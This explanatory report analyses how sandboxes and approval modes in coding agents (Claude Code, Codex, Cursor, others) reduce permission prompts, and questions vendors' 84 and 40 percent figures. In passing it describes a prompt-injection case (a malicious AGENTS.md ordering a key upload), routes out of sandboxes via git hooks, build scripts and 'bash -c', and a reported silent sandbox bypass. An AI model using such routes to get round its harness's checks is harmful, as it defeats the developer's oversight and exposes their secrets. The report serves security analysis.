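# Evidence on how much sandboxing reduces permission prompts in coding agents

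## Permission prompts, approval modes and sandboxes in coding agents

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent inside the Cursor code editor. The model proposes actions, and the software around it, called the harness, carries them out. The harness also decides when to show a permission prompt, a dialog in which the agent waits for the user to allow or deny one action. Instructions in the user's request can affect what the model attempts but not what the harness allows. Anthropic points out that Claude Code itself, rather than the model, enforces the permission rules.

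Sandboxing is one way vendors have tried to reduce these prompts. In an OS-level sandbox, the operating system limits the file and network access of a command and every process it starts. If a command cannot touch anything outside the project, the harness has less reason to ask about it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports 84 percent fewer prompts in the company's internal use, and Cursor reports 40 percent fewer stops. These figures depend on what the agent would have asked about without the sandbox. They don't measure whether people read the remaining prompts or whether the eliminated prompts had been preventing any harm.

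### One small task, four prompts

A developer might ask a coding agent to fix a date-parsing bug in a JavaScript project. The agent edits a source file, runs the tests with `npm test`, installs a date library with `npm install`, then commits the change and pushes a branch to GitHub in a single command line.

In Claude Code's Manual mode, with no stored rules and no sandbox, each of these four steps produces a prompt, but reading the code beforehand does not. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists reads as the only actions that run without asking in that mode, though a few harmless commands such as `echo` and `cat` also run without a prompt.

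Coding agents ask for permission because routine actions can be risky. Running a test suite executes arbitrary code, installing a package brings in code from strangers, and a push sends work off the machine. The agent may also be acting on hostile text in a file or web page that the model treats as a request, a problem known as prompt injection. Zed, which makes a code editor with its own agent, gives the example of a contributor's pull request that changes `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions for agents, to tell the agent to upload a secret key to an attacker's server. A developer who reads the permission prompt for that upload can stop it.

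The developer may not read every prompt. Four prompts are tolerable, but a longer task repeats the cycle of editing and testing and produces many more. Confirmation fatigue, which vendors usually call "approval fatigue", is the decline in attention to prompts as their number grows. Anthropic says that users who constantly click "approve" may stop paying close attention to what they approve, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives the same problem as a reason for sandboxing. Both companies cite the problem to justify a feature but give no measurement of it.

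### Approval modes, from most questions to fewest

An approval mode is a setting that decides which actions run immediately, which need a permission prompt, and which the harness refuses. Anthropic calls this a "permission mode" and Cursor calls it a "run mode". OpenAI splits it into two settings, a sandbox mode and an approval policy, and offers common combinations under simpler names.

The strictest setting prompts the user before nearly every action. In Claude Code this is Manual mode, which is still named `default` in configuration files although new interactive sessions no longer start in it. In Codex, the `untrusted` approval policy lets only known-safe read operations run without approval. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, Cursor deprecated its Ask Every Time mode in May 2026, and new users get the same behavior from the Allowlist mode with an empty list.

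Allow rules thin the questions out. An allow rule is a stored instruction that lets actions matching a pattern run without a prompt, and a "don't ask again" answer on a prompt typically stores one. After a rule such as `Bash(npm test)`, the second step of the example runs silently. The weakness is that a rule matches the text of a command and knows nothing of its effects. In Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, the company explains that broad entries such as `zsh`, and even the seemingly benign `find`, gave the agent more permissions than desired. Rules that forbid things leak as well. Zed shows that a ban on commands beginning with `git` does nothing about `bash -c 'git ...'`, or about a small script that calls git. (Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode has a confusingly similar name and does something else: it denies every action that would otherwise need a prompt, which suits automated pipelines where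 nobody is present to answer.)

The next mode, called `acceptEdits` in Claude Code, lets the agent create and change files in the working directory without a prompt. It also lets the agent run common file commands there, such as `mv`, `rm` and `sed`. The developer reviews the changes afterwards as a diff. In the example, this mode removes the first prompt but leaves the other three.

A classifier can make most of the remaining decisions in place of the user, as a second model does in Claude Code's auto mode. According to Anthropic, stored rules apply first, with some exceptions. Reads and edits inside the working directory then mostly pass without review, and nearly everything else goes to the classifier. Its default rules allow pushes to any branch of the current repository except those whose names mark them as deployment targets. They block force pushes, production deploys and commands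 that download code and immediately execute it. The example task would probably finish without a prompt. The date library is the less certain step, because the default rule covers only dependencies already declared in the project's manifest or lock file. When the classifier blocks an action, the model receives the reason and can try another way, and the user sees a notification. Prompts return only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

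Codex and Cursor both have a similar feature called Auto-review, but their classifiers come after the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's reviewer model checks only actions that already need approval, such as requests for network access, while work inside the sandbox continues without review. Cursor runs allowlisted calls first, sandboxes other shell commands where it can, and sends the rest to the classifier. Cursor warns that its classifier can wrongly allow or block calls, and Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

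The most permissive modes show almost no prompts. In Claude Code, the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag starts `bypassPermissions` mode. Codex has Full access, which also removes the sandbox, and Cursor has Run Everything. Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode still checks a few actions, such as those covered by the user's explicit "ask" rules and `rm` commands aimed at the home directory, though the user can turn off the `rm` check.

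OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, lists the newest Codex labels: Ask for approval, Auto-review and Full access. The modes correspond roughly as follows.

| What the user still answers | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly every action | Manual | `untrusted` policy, read-only sandbox | Allowlist with an empty list |
| Whatever no allow rule covers | Manual with allow rules | `untrusted` policy with command rules | Allowlist |
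| Commands, but not file edits | `acceptEdits` | `untrusted` policy, writable workspace | No separate mode |
| Mainly requests to leave the sandbox | Manual with the sandbox in auto-allow (file edits still prompt) | Ask for approval | Allowlist with sandboxing on |
| Little, since a classifier decides | Auto mode | Auto-review | Auto-review |
| Almost nothing | `bypassPermissions` | Full access | Run Everything |

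The word "auto" refers to different things in these products. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, but its "auto-allow" sandbox setting does not. The "Auto preset" in OpenAI's documentation is an older name for the pair of settings behind Ask for approval, which also has no classifier.

### How a sandbox replaces a question with a limit

A permission prompt shows the user the text of a command before it runs. With `npm test`, the user can learn very little from that text about what the command will do, because the tests can run any code. A sandbox restricts the process while it runs, without requiring the user to guess what the command will do.

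Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes the defaults for Claude Code. A sandboxed command can write to the working directory and its subfolders, but it cannot change shell configuration such as `~/.bashrc` or system programs in `/bin`. Network traffic must pass through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the requested host name against a list of allowed domains that is initially empty. Every process the command starts inherits the same limits, so if a package used by the test suite tries to rewrite `~/.bashrc`, the write fails even if the original command looked harmless.

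The file limit and the network limit depend on each other. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost the whole disk, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, and only the network limit stops it from sending them elsewhere. Conversely, Anthropic notes that a process with no file limits could easily escape the sandbox and regain network access. Git hooks, small scripts in a repository that git runs on events such as a commit, offer another way out. A hook that the agent writes inside the sandbox would later run outside it when the developer commits by hand. Codex therefore makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, and Cursor protects the hooks and the configuration file.

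The products rely on a handful of operating-system mechanisms:

- Seatbelt is the sandboxing framework built into macOS, and Chrome's own sandbox uses it too.
- Bubblewrap is a Linux program that starts a command with a private view of the file system, in which the harness can make chosen folders read-only.
- Landlock is a feature of the Linux kernel that restricts which files a process may touch.

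All of the agents discussed here use Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux, Claude Code, Codex and Zed use bubblewrap, while Cursor uses Landlock together with seccomp, a kernel filter that blocks unsafe system calls. If the Linux kernel lacks the necessary support, Cursor goes back to asking before it runs commands, according to the July 2026 edition of its *Run Modes*. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, it shows a warning and by default runs commands without the sandbox.

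Some legitimate work needs to cross the sandbox boundary, and permission prompts then return as escalations, which are requests to run something outside the sandbox because the sandbox has blocked it or would block it. In Claude Code, the model may examine the failure and retry the command unsandboxed. The retry goes through the ordinary permission flow, and an administrator can forbid it altogether.

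Sandboxing alone does not reduce permission prompts. Prompts fall because the harness approves sandboxed commands automatically, and the sandbox is the justification for doing so. Anthropic's July 2026 documentation describes two sandbox settings for Claude Code, auto-allow and regular permissions, which restrict files and network access identically. Sandboxed commands run without a prompt under auto-allow, but the user still has to approve every command under regular permissions. Anthropic recommends auto-allow specifically to people who want fewer prompts without a classifier. Codex also lets a developer combine a writable workspace sandbox with the `untrusted` policy and continue approving commands that the sandbox already contains. Anyone who counts prompts "with the sandbox on" therefore has to specify which setting was active.

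### A sandbox around the shell, or a container around the agent

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's tools for reading and editing files run directly on the developer's machine, as do MCP servers (external tools that connect to the agent through a shared protocol) and hooks that the developer has attached to the harness. These keep their own permission rules, so with auto-allow on, Claude Code in Manual mode still prompts when the agent changes a line with its edit tool, but not when it makes the same change with `sed` in the shell.

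The same design leaves a gap in protection. Zed also sandboxes its terminal but not its edit tool, and it describes how an agent could use the edit tool to add a build script to a Rust project. The script would then run outside the sandbox when the developer builds the project in an ordinary terminal.

The alternative is to run the whole agent inside the boundary, so that file tools, MCP servers and hooks are subject to the same limits as shell commands. One way to do this is with a devcontainer, a development environment defined in a configuration file and run in a container, apart from the host machine. A virtual machine provides stronger isolation because it has its own kernel. Anthropic also publishes the component behind its shell sandbox as a standalone program that can wrap the entire Claude Code process without a container.

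The choice matters most for unattended runs, in which nobody approves the agent's individual actions. Anthropic considers the shell sandbox alone insufficient for fully unattended work, and tells users to use the skip-permissions flag only inside a container, a virtual machine or the standalone sandbox. It publishes an example devcontainer with a restrictive firewall for this purpose. Vendors' cloud services go further in isolating agents. For example, Cursor's Cloud Agents each get a dedicated machine and never ask for approval.

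None of these outer boundaries changes the number of prompts by itself. An agent in Manual mode prompts as often inside a container as outside it. To reduce prompts, the developer still has to choose a mode that requires fewer approvals.

### Which products sandbox by default

Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default mode. On launch, it recommends a writable workspace for folders under version control and read-only access for others. In Cursor, the recommended default since version 3.6 (May 2026) has been Auto-review, which sandboxes shell commands where possible. Zed has sandboxed its agent's terminal and fetch tools by default since release 1.14, except in Windows shells outside the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

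Developers still have to turn on Claude Code's shell sandbox themselves, with the `/sandbox` command or a line in a settings file, unless their organization enforces it centrally. But from version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan, with some exceptions such as organizations under a HIPAA configuration for health data. By default, then, Claude Code uses a classifier in place of permission prompts, while Codex uses a sandbox and Cursor uses both.

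### The same task with the sandbox on

Here is the date-parsing fix again. The entries follow from the vendors' documented defaults and assume that the developer has stored no rules.

| Step | Claude Code, Manual, no sandbox | Claude Code, Manual, sandbox in auto-allow | Codex, Ask for approval | Cursor, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file | Prompt | Prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
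| Run the tests | Prompt | **Prompt vanishes** | No prompt | No prompt |
| Install a package | Prompt | Prompt about the registry's domain, until the user allows it | Prompt, because the network is off | No prompt, since the registry is on the default list |
| Commit and push | Prompt | Prompt about GitHub's domain, until the user allows it | Prompt, because the network is off and `.git` is read-only | Probably no prompt, since GitHub is on the default list |

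In Claude Code, sandboxing by itself removes only the prompt for the test run. The package and the push still trigger prompts, but the developer now approves or rejects a domain instead of a command. These prompts also disappear once both domains are on the allowed list. The actual number of prompts may be slightly higher because `npm` sometimes needs to write outside the project folder, which triggers an escalation.

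Codex and Cursor both sandbox the shell here, but they differ by two prompts. Much of the difference comes from their default network access. Cursor's sandbox lets commands reach a long list of package registries and code hosts, including GitHub, while Codex blocks network access until the user allows it. A push in Cursor can therefore send code off the machine without a prompt.

In Claude Code, the percentage of prompts the sandbox removes depends heavily on the approval mode and on which domains are already allowed. On the first run, the sandbox reduces the prompts from four to three, or by 25 percent. With the two domains already allowed, it reduces them from four to one, or by 75 percent. For a developer in `acceptEdits` mode, who starts with three prompts, it removes all of them. In auto mode, now the default for new sessions, the sandbox may have no prompts left to remove because the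 classifier already handles approvals.

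## The published reductions of 84 and 40 percent

Anthropic and Cursor have each published a single percentage for a large body of real work, but neither has described the approval modes and allowed domains behind it. Both companies sell the product they measured, and both published the figure in a post promoting the sandbox. The figures may still be right, but outsiders can't check them because the usage data are private. Anthropic has released its sandbox's code, so outsiders can inspect the restrictions it enforces, but not the count of prompts.

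### Anthropic's 84 percent

Anthropic first gave its figure on October 20, 2025, in the post that introduced the sandbox. It wrote of its own use of Claude Code, "In our internal usage, we've found that sandboxing safely reduces permission prompts by 84%." The default mode at the time resembled today's Manual mode. If the staff worked from that default, the sandbox had many prompts to remove, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they did. Employees who had already stored allow rules for their usual commands would have started with fewer prompts.

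It is also unclear which sandbox the 84 percent figure covers. Anthropic launched two features that day, a sandbox for shell commands on the developer's machine and Claude Code on the web, which runs each session on an isolated cloud server. The figure appears directly after a description of both. In a cloud session the agent has full access to its server, so these sessions probably need few permission prompts, and including them would raise the figure.

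An apparent draft of the same post, dated October 8, 2025, is still online with placeholders for links. In it, Anthropic promises fewer prompts but gives no percentage. Anthropic may have added the number late, but the draft doesn't show when the company collected its data.

The figure appears again in Anthropic's May 2026 post *How we contain Claude across products*, an account of the company's security designs and their failures. The post says that Anthropic shipped the sandbox because users had tired of approving prompts, and that "the result was an 84% reduction in permission prompts." It no longer mentions that the figure came from internal usage, so a reader could easily assume it describes Claude Code's customers. It is probably the old measurement, because a new one, on different people and newer models, would be unlikely to produce the same percentage. Anthropic could probably produce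 a customer figure, since the post also cites telemetry on how often users approve prompts.

Neither post gives:

- the number of users or sessions
- the period of the measurement
- the unit, such as prompts per session, per task or per command
- the comparison group
- the spread between users

The measured reduction can differ greatly depending on whether prompts are counted per action or per session. Suppose a session of 100 actions produces 25 prompts without a sandbox and 4 with one, a cut of 84 percent. If developers respond to the fewer prompts by giving the agent tasks three times as long, each sandboxed session produces 12 prompts. The cut per session is then only 52 percent, while the cut per action is still 84 percent.

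The size of the reduction also depends on what was compared. Anthropic may have compared the same employees before and after they turned the sandbox on, or employees who used it with employees who didn't. It may also have looked only at sandboxed sessions and counted each command that would have needed a prompt under the old rules as a prompt avoided. That last method tends to overstate the reduction, because an agent that can run commands freely may run more of them than it would if a person had to approve each one.

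Total prompts can fall by 84 percent even if most developers see no change. Suppose nine developers each see ten prompts a week and a tenth sees 900. If the tenth developer's prompts fall to 68 and the others' stay the same, the total falls by 84 percent. Publishing the median per developer beside the total would reveal such a case.

Finally, the October sentence contains the word "safely," and no measurement of safety accompanies it.

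### Cursor's 40 percent

In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, published on February 18, 2026, Cursor engineers Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland wrote that sandboxed agents "stop 40% less often" than unsandboxed ones, and that this saves users "hours of manual review and approval." The accompanying chart's text description only repeats the headline and doesn't include a unit. The post doesn't give the number of users, the period or the spread.

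The engineers don't define a "stop". They seem to mean a pause for approval, because the preceding sentences are about agents that request approval only when they need to leave the sandbox, most often to reach the internet. But an agent can also stop to ask what the user meant, or because it has failed or finished. Sandboxing can't prevent those stops, so if the count includes them, the percentage understates how much sandboxing reduces permission prompts.

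Cursor at least names a comparison group, unsandboxed agents, but it doesn't say how agents came to be in one group or the other. In version 2.0 of its editor, Cursor offered the sandbox only to macOS users on individual plans, who could turn it off. It used its older allowlist for models that didn't support the sandbox. By February, the company had extended the sandbox to Linux and Windows and to enterprise customers. At any point in the rollout, the two groups could have differed in operating system, subscription and model, each of which could affect how often an agent stops.

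Cursor also changed its agent harness to work with the sandbox. When Betts and colleagues tested agents with and without the sandbox on Cursor Bench, the company's internal benchmark, the sandboxed agents often retried a blocked command repeatedly without requesting more permissions. Cursor had already rewritten the description of the shell tool, and it then rewrote the messages the model receives after a failure so that they name the restriction responsible and sometimes recommend an escalation. The 40 percent reduction therefore presumably reflects both the sandbox and these changes, and the sandbox alone might have reduced prompts less. The engineers report that benchmark performance "improved significantly" after the new messages but give no scores, and they don't say whether sandboxed agents complete as many tasks as unsandboxed ones.

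The post has one more number. About a third of requests on supported platforms ran with the sandbox by then.

### How the reduction depends on coverage and escalation

A simple formula shows what has to be true for a sandbox to remove a given share of prompts. Take the prompts that a group of users would see without the sandbox as the baseline, and assume for the moment that the agent attempts the same work either way. Then

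reduction = s(1 − e) − n

Here *s* is the share of baseline prompts that concern actions the sandbox covers. Of those, a share *e* still leads to a prompt because the action needs escalation. The last term, *n*, is the number of prompts that did not exist before the sandbox, divided by the number of baseline prompts.

The formula can be derived from 100 prompts. The sandbox doesn't affect 100(1 − s) of them. It covers the other 100s, but 100se of those still prompt the user, as escalations. Adding the 100n new prompts brings the total to 100(1 − s + se + n). Subtracting that total from 100 and dividing by 100 gives the formula.

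A sandbox adds prompts when it blocks something that used to run without one. For example, a developer may have an allow rule for `npm install`. With no sandbox, the command reaches the package registry without a prompt. With Claude Code's sandbox on, the first connection to the registry's domain triggers a prompt despite the rule.

The published percentages are easy to reproduce with invented values:

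| Invented case | s | e | n | Of 100 baseline prompts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide coverage, few escalations | 0.9 | 1/15 | 0 | 90 covered, 6 of them escalate | 84% |
| Narrower coverage, more escalations | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0 | 60 covered, 20 of them escalate | 40% |
| Wide coverage, many escalations | 0.9 | 5/9 | 0 | 90 covered, 50 of them escalate | 40% |
| Wide coverage, some escalations, new prompts | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.2 | 90 covered, 30 of them escalate, 20 new | 40% |

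Three different situations can produce a 40 percent reduction in prompts. The sandbox may leave many actions uncovered, it may cover nearly everything but block work the agent needs to do, or it may also interrupt work that never needed approval before. A vendor would fix each of these differently, and the headline number alone doesn't show which one occurred.

Since *e* and *n* in the formula cannot be negative, the reduction cannot exceed *s*. If Anthropic's figure refers to the shell sandbox alone, at least 84 percent of the staff's baseline prompts must have concerned shell commands, leaving at most 16 percent for file edits, external tools and everything else outside the sandbox. In the date-parsing task, the file edit was one prompt of four, so the sandbox could not have reduced prompts by more than 75 percent for a developer in Manual mode. Anthropic's figure may be higher because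 its employees let Claude Code edit files without asking, or because their agents ran many more commands than they made edits. The sandbox may also have changed how the agent worked, for instance by leading it to edit files through the shell. In that case, the assumption of equal work is false and the bound does not apply.

A sandbox can also increase the number of prompts. Suppose the developer in the example has stored allow rules for all three shell commands but still approves edits. Without the sandbox, the task produces one prompt. With the sandbox on and no domains allowed yet, it produces three, because the edit still needs approval and connecting to the registry and to GitHub triggers a prompt for each domain. The domain prompts should appear only once per domain if the user stores the answers, but a careful user of allow rules may at first see more prompts with a sandbox than without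 one.

### Why the two percentages cannot be ranked

The two companies measured different things, so the gap between 84 and 40 percent is not evidence that Claude Code has the better sandbox.

| | 84 percent (Claude Code) | 40 percent (Cursor) |
|---|---|---|
| What fell | Permission prompts | "Stops," with no definition |
| Whose work | Anthropic's staff | Apparently Cursor's customers |
| Default before the sandbox | Ask before edits and nearly all commands | Allowlist |
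| Network access in the sandbox at launch | Domains that the user approves | None, unless the user turns it on |
| Comparison group | Not stated | Unsandboxed agents, with no description of their users |

Several explanations for the gap are plausible. All of them are hypotheses, since neither company has published data that could test them.

Different starting points may account for much of the gap between the two figures. Claude Code's default was to prompt for almost every command, while Cursor already had an allowlist and presented the sandbox as an improvement on it. An allowlist removes prompts for routine commands that a sandbox would also have removed, so the sandbox has fewer left to remove. Suppose a sandbox would remove 84 of 100 prompts and leave 16. If an allowlist had already removed 73 of those 84, the same sandbox would cut the remaining 27 prompts to 16, a reduction of 41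 percent.

A second hypothesis is that Cursor's count of stops included some that were not permission prompts. If only half were permission prompts and the sandbox removed 80 percent of those, total stops would fall by 40 percent.

Differences in network access could matter too. Cursor's first sandbox blocked all network access by default, and its engineers name internet access as the most common reason for leaving the sandbox. Anthropic's employees could approve a domain once and let later commands use it. People at one company also tend to use the same few internal services and package registries, so a short list of domains might cover most of their needs, while Cursor's customers work on many kinds of projects.

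Self-selection could also affect these figures. Developers who leave a sandbox on may be those whose work suits it, such as people who rarely need the network, while others turn it off when it breaks something. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a research paper that collects public failure reports about coding agents, lists a complaint that Claude Code's sandbox blocked `git push` over SSH and forced users to disable it altogether. If such users then count as unsandboxed, only people with few escalations remain in the sandboxed group, and the reduction looks larger than it would for everyone.

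Selection can also make the sandbox look less useful than it is. Cursor's unsandboxed agents might include those in Run Everything mode, which almost never stop for approval and would lower the comparison group's average number of stops. User experience also affects the baseline. Anthropic's May 2026 post reports that experienced Claude Code users auto-approve about twice as often as new ones, but nobody outside the companies knows how experienced the users in each group were.

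Even a fair comparison of the percentages would not show how many prompts remain, which is what a developer notices. For example, a developer whose prompts fall from 50 a day to 8, an 84 percent reduction, still sees more than one whose prompts fall from 10 to 6, a 40 percent reduction. Neither company has published an absolute count.

The 84 percent figure is also out of date, because new Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode. *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14*, a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax, dates the switch on the Pro, Max and Team plans to August 14, 2026.

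### How much a partly adopted sandbox removes

The reduction among sandboxed agents is larger than the reduction across all users, because some requests run outside the sandbox. Of the two companies, only Cursor has published the share of requests that run in the sandbox, which is a third. If 300 requests would each cause one stop without a sandbox, the 100 that run in the sandbox cause 60 stops after the 40 percent reduction, and the other 200 still cause 200. The total falls from 300 to 260, or by about 13 percent.

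This assumes that, without the sandbox, the sandboxed requests would have caused as many stops per request as the others. If they would have caused twice as many per request, they would have accounted for half of all stops, and the total falls by 20 percent. If they would have caused half as many, they would have accounted for a fifth, and the total falls by 8 percent. The calculation also excludes platforms that Cursor's sandbox doesn't support, because the company's one-third figure excludes them.

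Anthropic has published no adoption figure with its claim, but a small survey gives a rough idea of how common sandboxes are in general. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a virtual-machine sandbox for coding agents on macOS, reports a survey of 68 coding-agent users, 59 of whom used Claude Code. Of the 68, 26 (38 percent) were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never tried one.

If 38 percent of all Claude Code prompts came from people who then turned on its sandbox, and their prompts fell by the full 84 percent, the total would fall by about 32 percent. Both assumptions are generous. The sample of 68 is small, heavy users may be more or less likely than others to use a sandbox, and respondents who run the agent in a container count as sandbox users even though a container alone removes no prompts.

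### What OpenAI, GitHub, Microsoft and Google have published

No other large vendor appears to have published a comparable percentage as of October 2026, though OpenAI comes closest. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe what they call an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 crossed its boundary. With manual approval, each of the 720 would have interrupted the user.

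The reduction in prompts can't be calculated from these figures, because the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox include an unknown number that would have run without a prompt anyway, such as reading a file under most approval modes. If all 10,000 actions would have needed approval without a sandbox, the sandbox removed 93 percent of the prompts. If 4,500 would have needed it, the reduction was 84 percent, and if 1,200 would have, it was 40 percent. OpenAI's snapshot is thus compatible with either Anthropic's figure or Cursor's, depending on a baseline that nobody has reported. Trębacz and colleagues themselves warn that the ratios depend on the use case, the environment and the sandbox configuration.

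Codex reportedly stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often in Auto-review mode than in manual approval mode. Both modes use a sandbox, so the reduction comes from having a reviewer model answer the escalations instead of the user. In the snapshot, the reviewer model approved 713 of the 720 escalations and denied 7. Codex found a safer route after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3, so the user was interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

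OpenAI could have made a real before-and-after comparison on Windows, where Codex had no sandbox when David Wiesen joined its engineering team in September 2025. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains that users either approved nearly every command, including reads, or switched to Full Access and approved nothing. Once the sandbox arrived, users who had been approving commands probably saw a very large reduction in prompts, while those on Full Access could only see an increase because they had started with none. Wiesen gives no figure for either group. The comparison is harder to make on macOS and Linux, because OpenAI turns the sandbox on by default there and anyone who works without it has made an unusual choice.

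According to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), the company uses its logs to track how often the network sandbox blocks an action or prompts the user. It has not published the counts.

GitHub (2026) put local sandboxes for its Copilot agent into public preview in June, beginning with the shell commands that Copilot runs. The announcement includes no figure for prompts. Any future figure would need careful reading because the Copilot sandbox allows outbound network access by default, according to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*. A package installation that triggers an escalation in Codex could go through in Copilot without one. A looser boundary lowers *e* in the formula, so a vendor can report a larger reduction in prompts by restricting the agent less.

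Google hasn't published a figure either. *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*, Google's tutorial for its command-line agent, lists settings with sandbox mode off.

### What a convincing measurement would report

Random assignment is the best remedy for self-selection. A vendor would choose at random which users get the sandbox and analyze everyone in their assigned group, including those who later turn it off. Otherwise, the users with the most escalations drop out of the sandboxed group, which inflates the measured reduction in prompts. Assigning by user is probably better than assigning by session, since a domain approved in one session can remove a prompt from the next.

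Vendors already run experiments of this kind. *How we made GitHub Copilot CLI more selective about delegation* lists A/B experiments, which give different users different versions of a product, among the methods GitHub used for another change to its agent. Cursor released its sandbox gradually, so it could have chosen the early users at random and compared them with those still waiting, but its engineers mention only the feedback they received.

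A test of Claude Code would need a third group to separate the effect of the sandbox from that of the automatic approval that comes with it. This group would use the sandbox with regular permissions, where the user still approves every command. Comparing the two sandboxed groups would isolate the effect of automatic approval. Comparing the third group with the group that has no sandbox would show how many new prompts the boundary creates, which is the *n* in the formula.

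The report should give prompts per session and per completed task, as absolute numbers, with the spread across users. Its margin of error should treat each user as one unit, because prompts from the same person are not independent observations. It should also state the approval mode, stored rules and allowed domains at the start, as well as the operating system. NCC Group, a security firm that examined Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, points out that sandboxes differ between operating systems and that some agents leave them off by default.

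Task completion needs to be reported in the same table as the number of prompts. An agent that gives up when the sandbox blocks it produces few prompts, and so does one that keeps retrying a command that cannot succeed, as Cursor's did before the company changed its error messages. Both would count as improvements if prompts were the only measure. Measuring task completion would make it possible to detect agents that give up, and measuring time per task would make it possible to detect the retries.

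A vendor should also count the commands that run outside the sandbox without a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a public report that Claude Code silently bypassed its sandbox when the user had set shell commands to run automatically. Such a bypass lowers the number of prompts just as a contained command does, but the command runs without asking the developer and without the sandbox's restrictions.

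## Prompts counted under controlled conditions

Neither Anthropic nor Cursor says whether the agents it compared were doing the same work. Zhong and colleagues, who collected the failure reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, also gave four coding agents the same 112 small file tasks and counted how often each one needed the user.

### The same 112 tasks in four agents

Each task is a single operation, such as reading, copying or deleting a file. The file is inside the project, outside it, or reached through a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location. The tasks combine 18 operations with five to seven kinds of path.

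A program acting as the user started each agent in a simulated terminal and a fresh folder, typed the request and watched the screen for permission prompts. It allowed every action and chose "don't ask again" wherever the agent offered it. Some people answer prompts in much the same way. In the screening for the user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts.

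Zhong and colleagues counted each time the user had to act before the agent could continue. They told the agents to use shell commands, because the built-in file tools differ between products. Claude Code ran without its sandbox, while Codex ran commands in its sandbox and prompted when a command had to run outside it. The last column shows Claude Code running on YoloFS, a file system the researchers built.

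| Average prompts per task | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot | Gemini | Claude Code with YoloFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File inside the project | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0 |
| File outside the project | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| File behind a symbolic link | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| All tasks | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

Codex needed no prompts inside the project. It needed about 27 percent fewer prompts than Claude Code outside the project and 40 percent fewer behind symbolic links. Across all 112 tasks, it needed about 56 percent fewer, though the overall figure could be from 47 to 63 percent because the published averages have only one decimal place.

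Codex completed every task, so it didn't reduce prompts by giving up. Claude Code completed 98 percent of tasks. Gemini completed only 75 percent, mostly because its built-in policy blocks paths outside the project, and its repeated attempts to reach those paths produced more prompts.

### The mix of tasks sets the headline figure

The 56 percent figure depends on how many tasks of each kind the researchers included, because the figure was 100 percent for work inside the project and 27 percent for work outside it. Judging by the list of operations and the averages, about 54 tasks stayed inside the project, 36 went outside it directly and 22 went through a symbolic link. This mix comes from pairing operations with paths and is not based on what agents do in ordinary work.

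A different mix would have produced a very different headline result from the same two agents. The next table applies the measured averages to hypothetical mixes, leaving out symbolic links.

| Share of tasks inside the project | Claude Code | Codex | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 0.80 | 27% |
| 23% | 1.03 | 0.62 | 40% |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.40 | 58% |
| 83% | 0.85 | 0.14 | 84% |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0 | 100% |

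Both vendors' percentages appear in the last column, although neither agent has changed, so two groups of users with identical software could report 40 and 84 percent. This doesn't show that Anthropic's staff worked inside their projects 83 percent of the time.

The experiment also includes no tasks that need the network. A set with package installations and pushes would probably have produced more prompts in Codex.

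### Fewer prompts, more tool calls

Codex made an average of 1.8 tool calls per task, compared with 1.0 for Claude Code. Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to how Codex handles blocked commands. It first tries a command inside the sandbox and, if the command is blocked, prompts the user and runs it again outside.

| Average tool calls per task | Claude Code | Codex | Claude Code with YoloFS |
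|---|---|---|---|
| File inside the project | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| File outside the project | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| File behind a symbolic link | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| All tasks | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Reruns probably explain only part of the extra calls. Codex made 1.4 calls per task even inside the project, where it never prompted and so had no approved commands to rerun. Over all tasks, it made 0.8 more calls than Claude Code but produced only 0.4 prompts. If each prompt led to one rerun, reruns would account for about half of the extra calls. The rest may come from retries inside the sandbox or from differences between the models.

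An extra tool call takes more time and model usage but doesn't interrupt anyone, so most developers would likely accept it on tasks this small. The added time and usage matter more when the blocked command is a ten-minute build that fails near the end.

### Prompts about paths instead of commands

YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the disk, reaches the same average as Codex by a different method. It holds back every change the agent makes, and the user later reviews the collected changes and commits them to the disk or discards them. Because the user can still undo an unwanted edit or deletion at that point, the agent needs no approval for changes inside the project.

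Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts before access to sensitive places such as the user's home directory. If the agent runs `cargo build` and a malicious dependency tries to read the developer's SSH key, YoloFS pauses the build and shows the user the path `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, the kind of access and the name of the program. An ordinary prompt would have shown `cargo build` before the command started. The user can turn the answer into a rule for that path or for a whole folder, and the rule then applies to every command.

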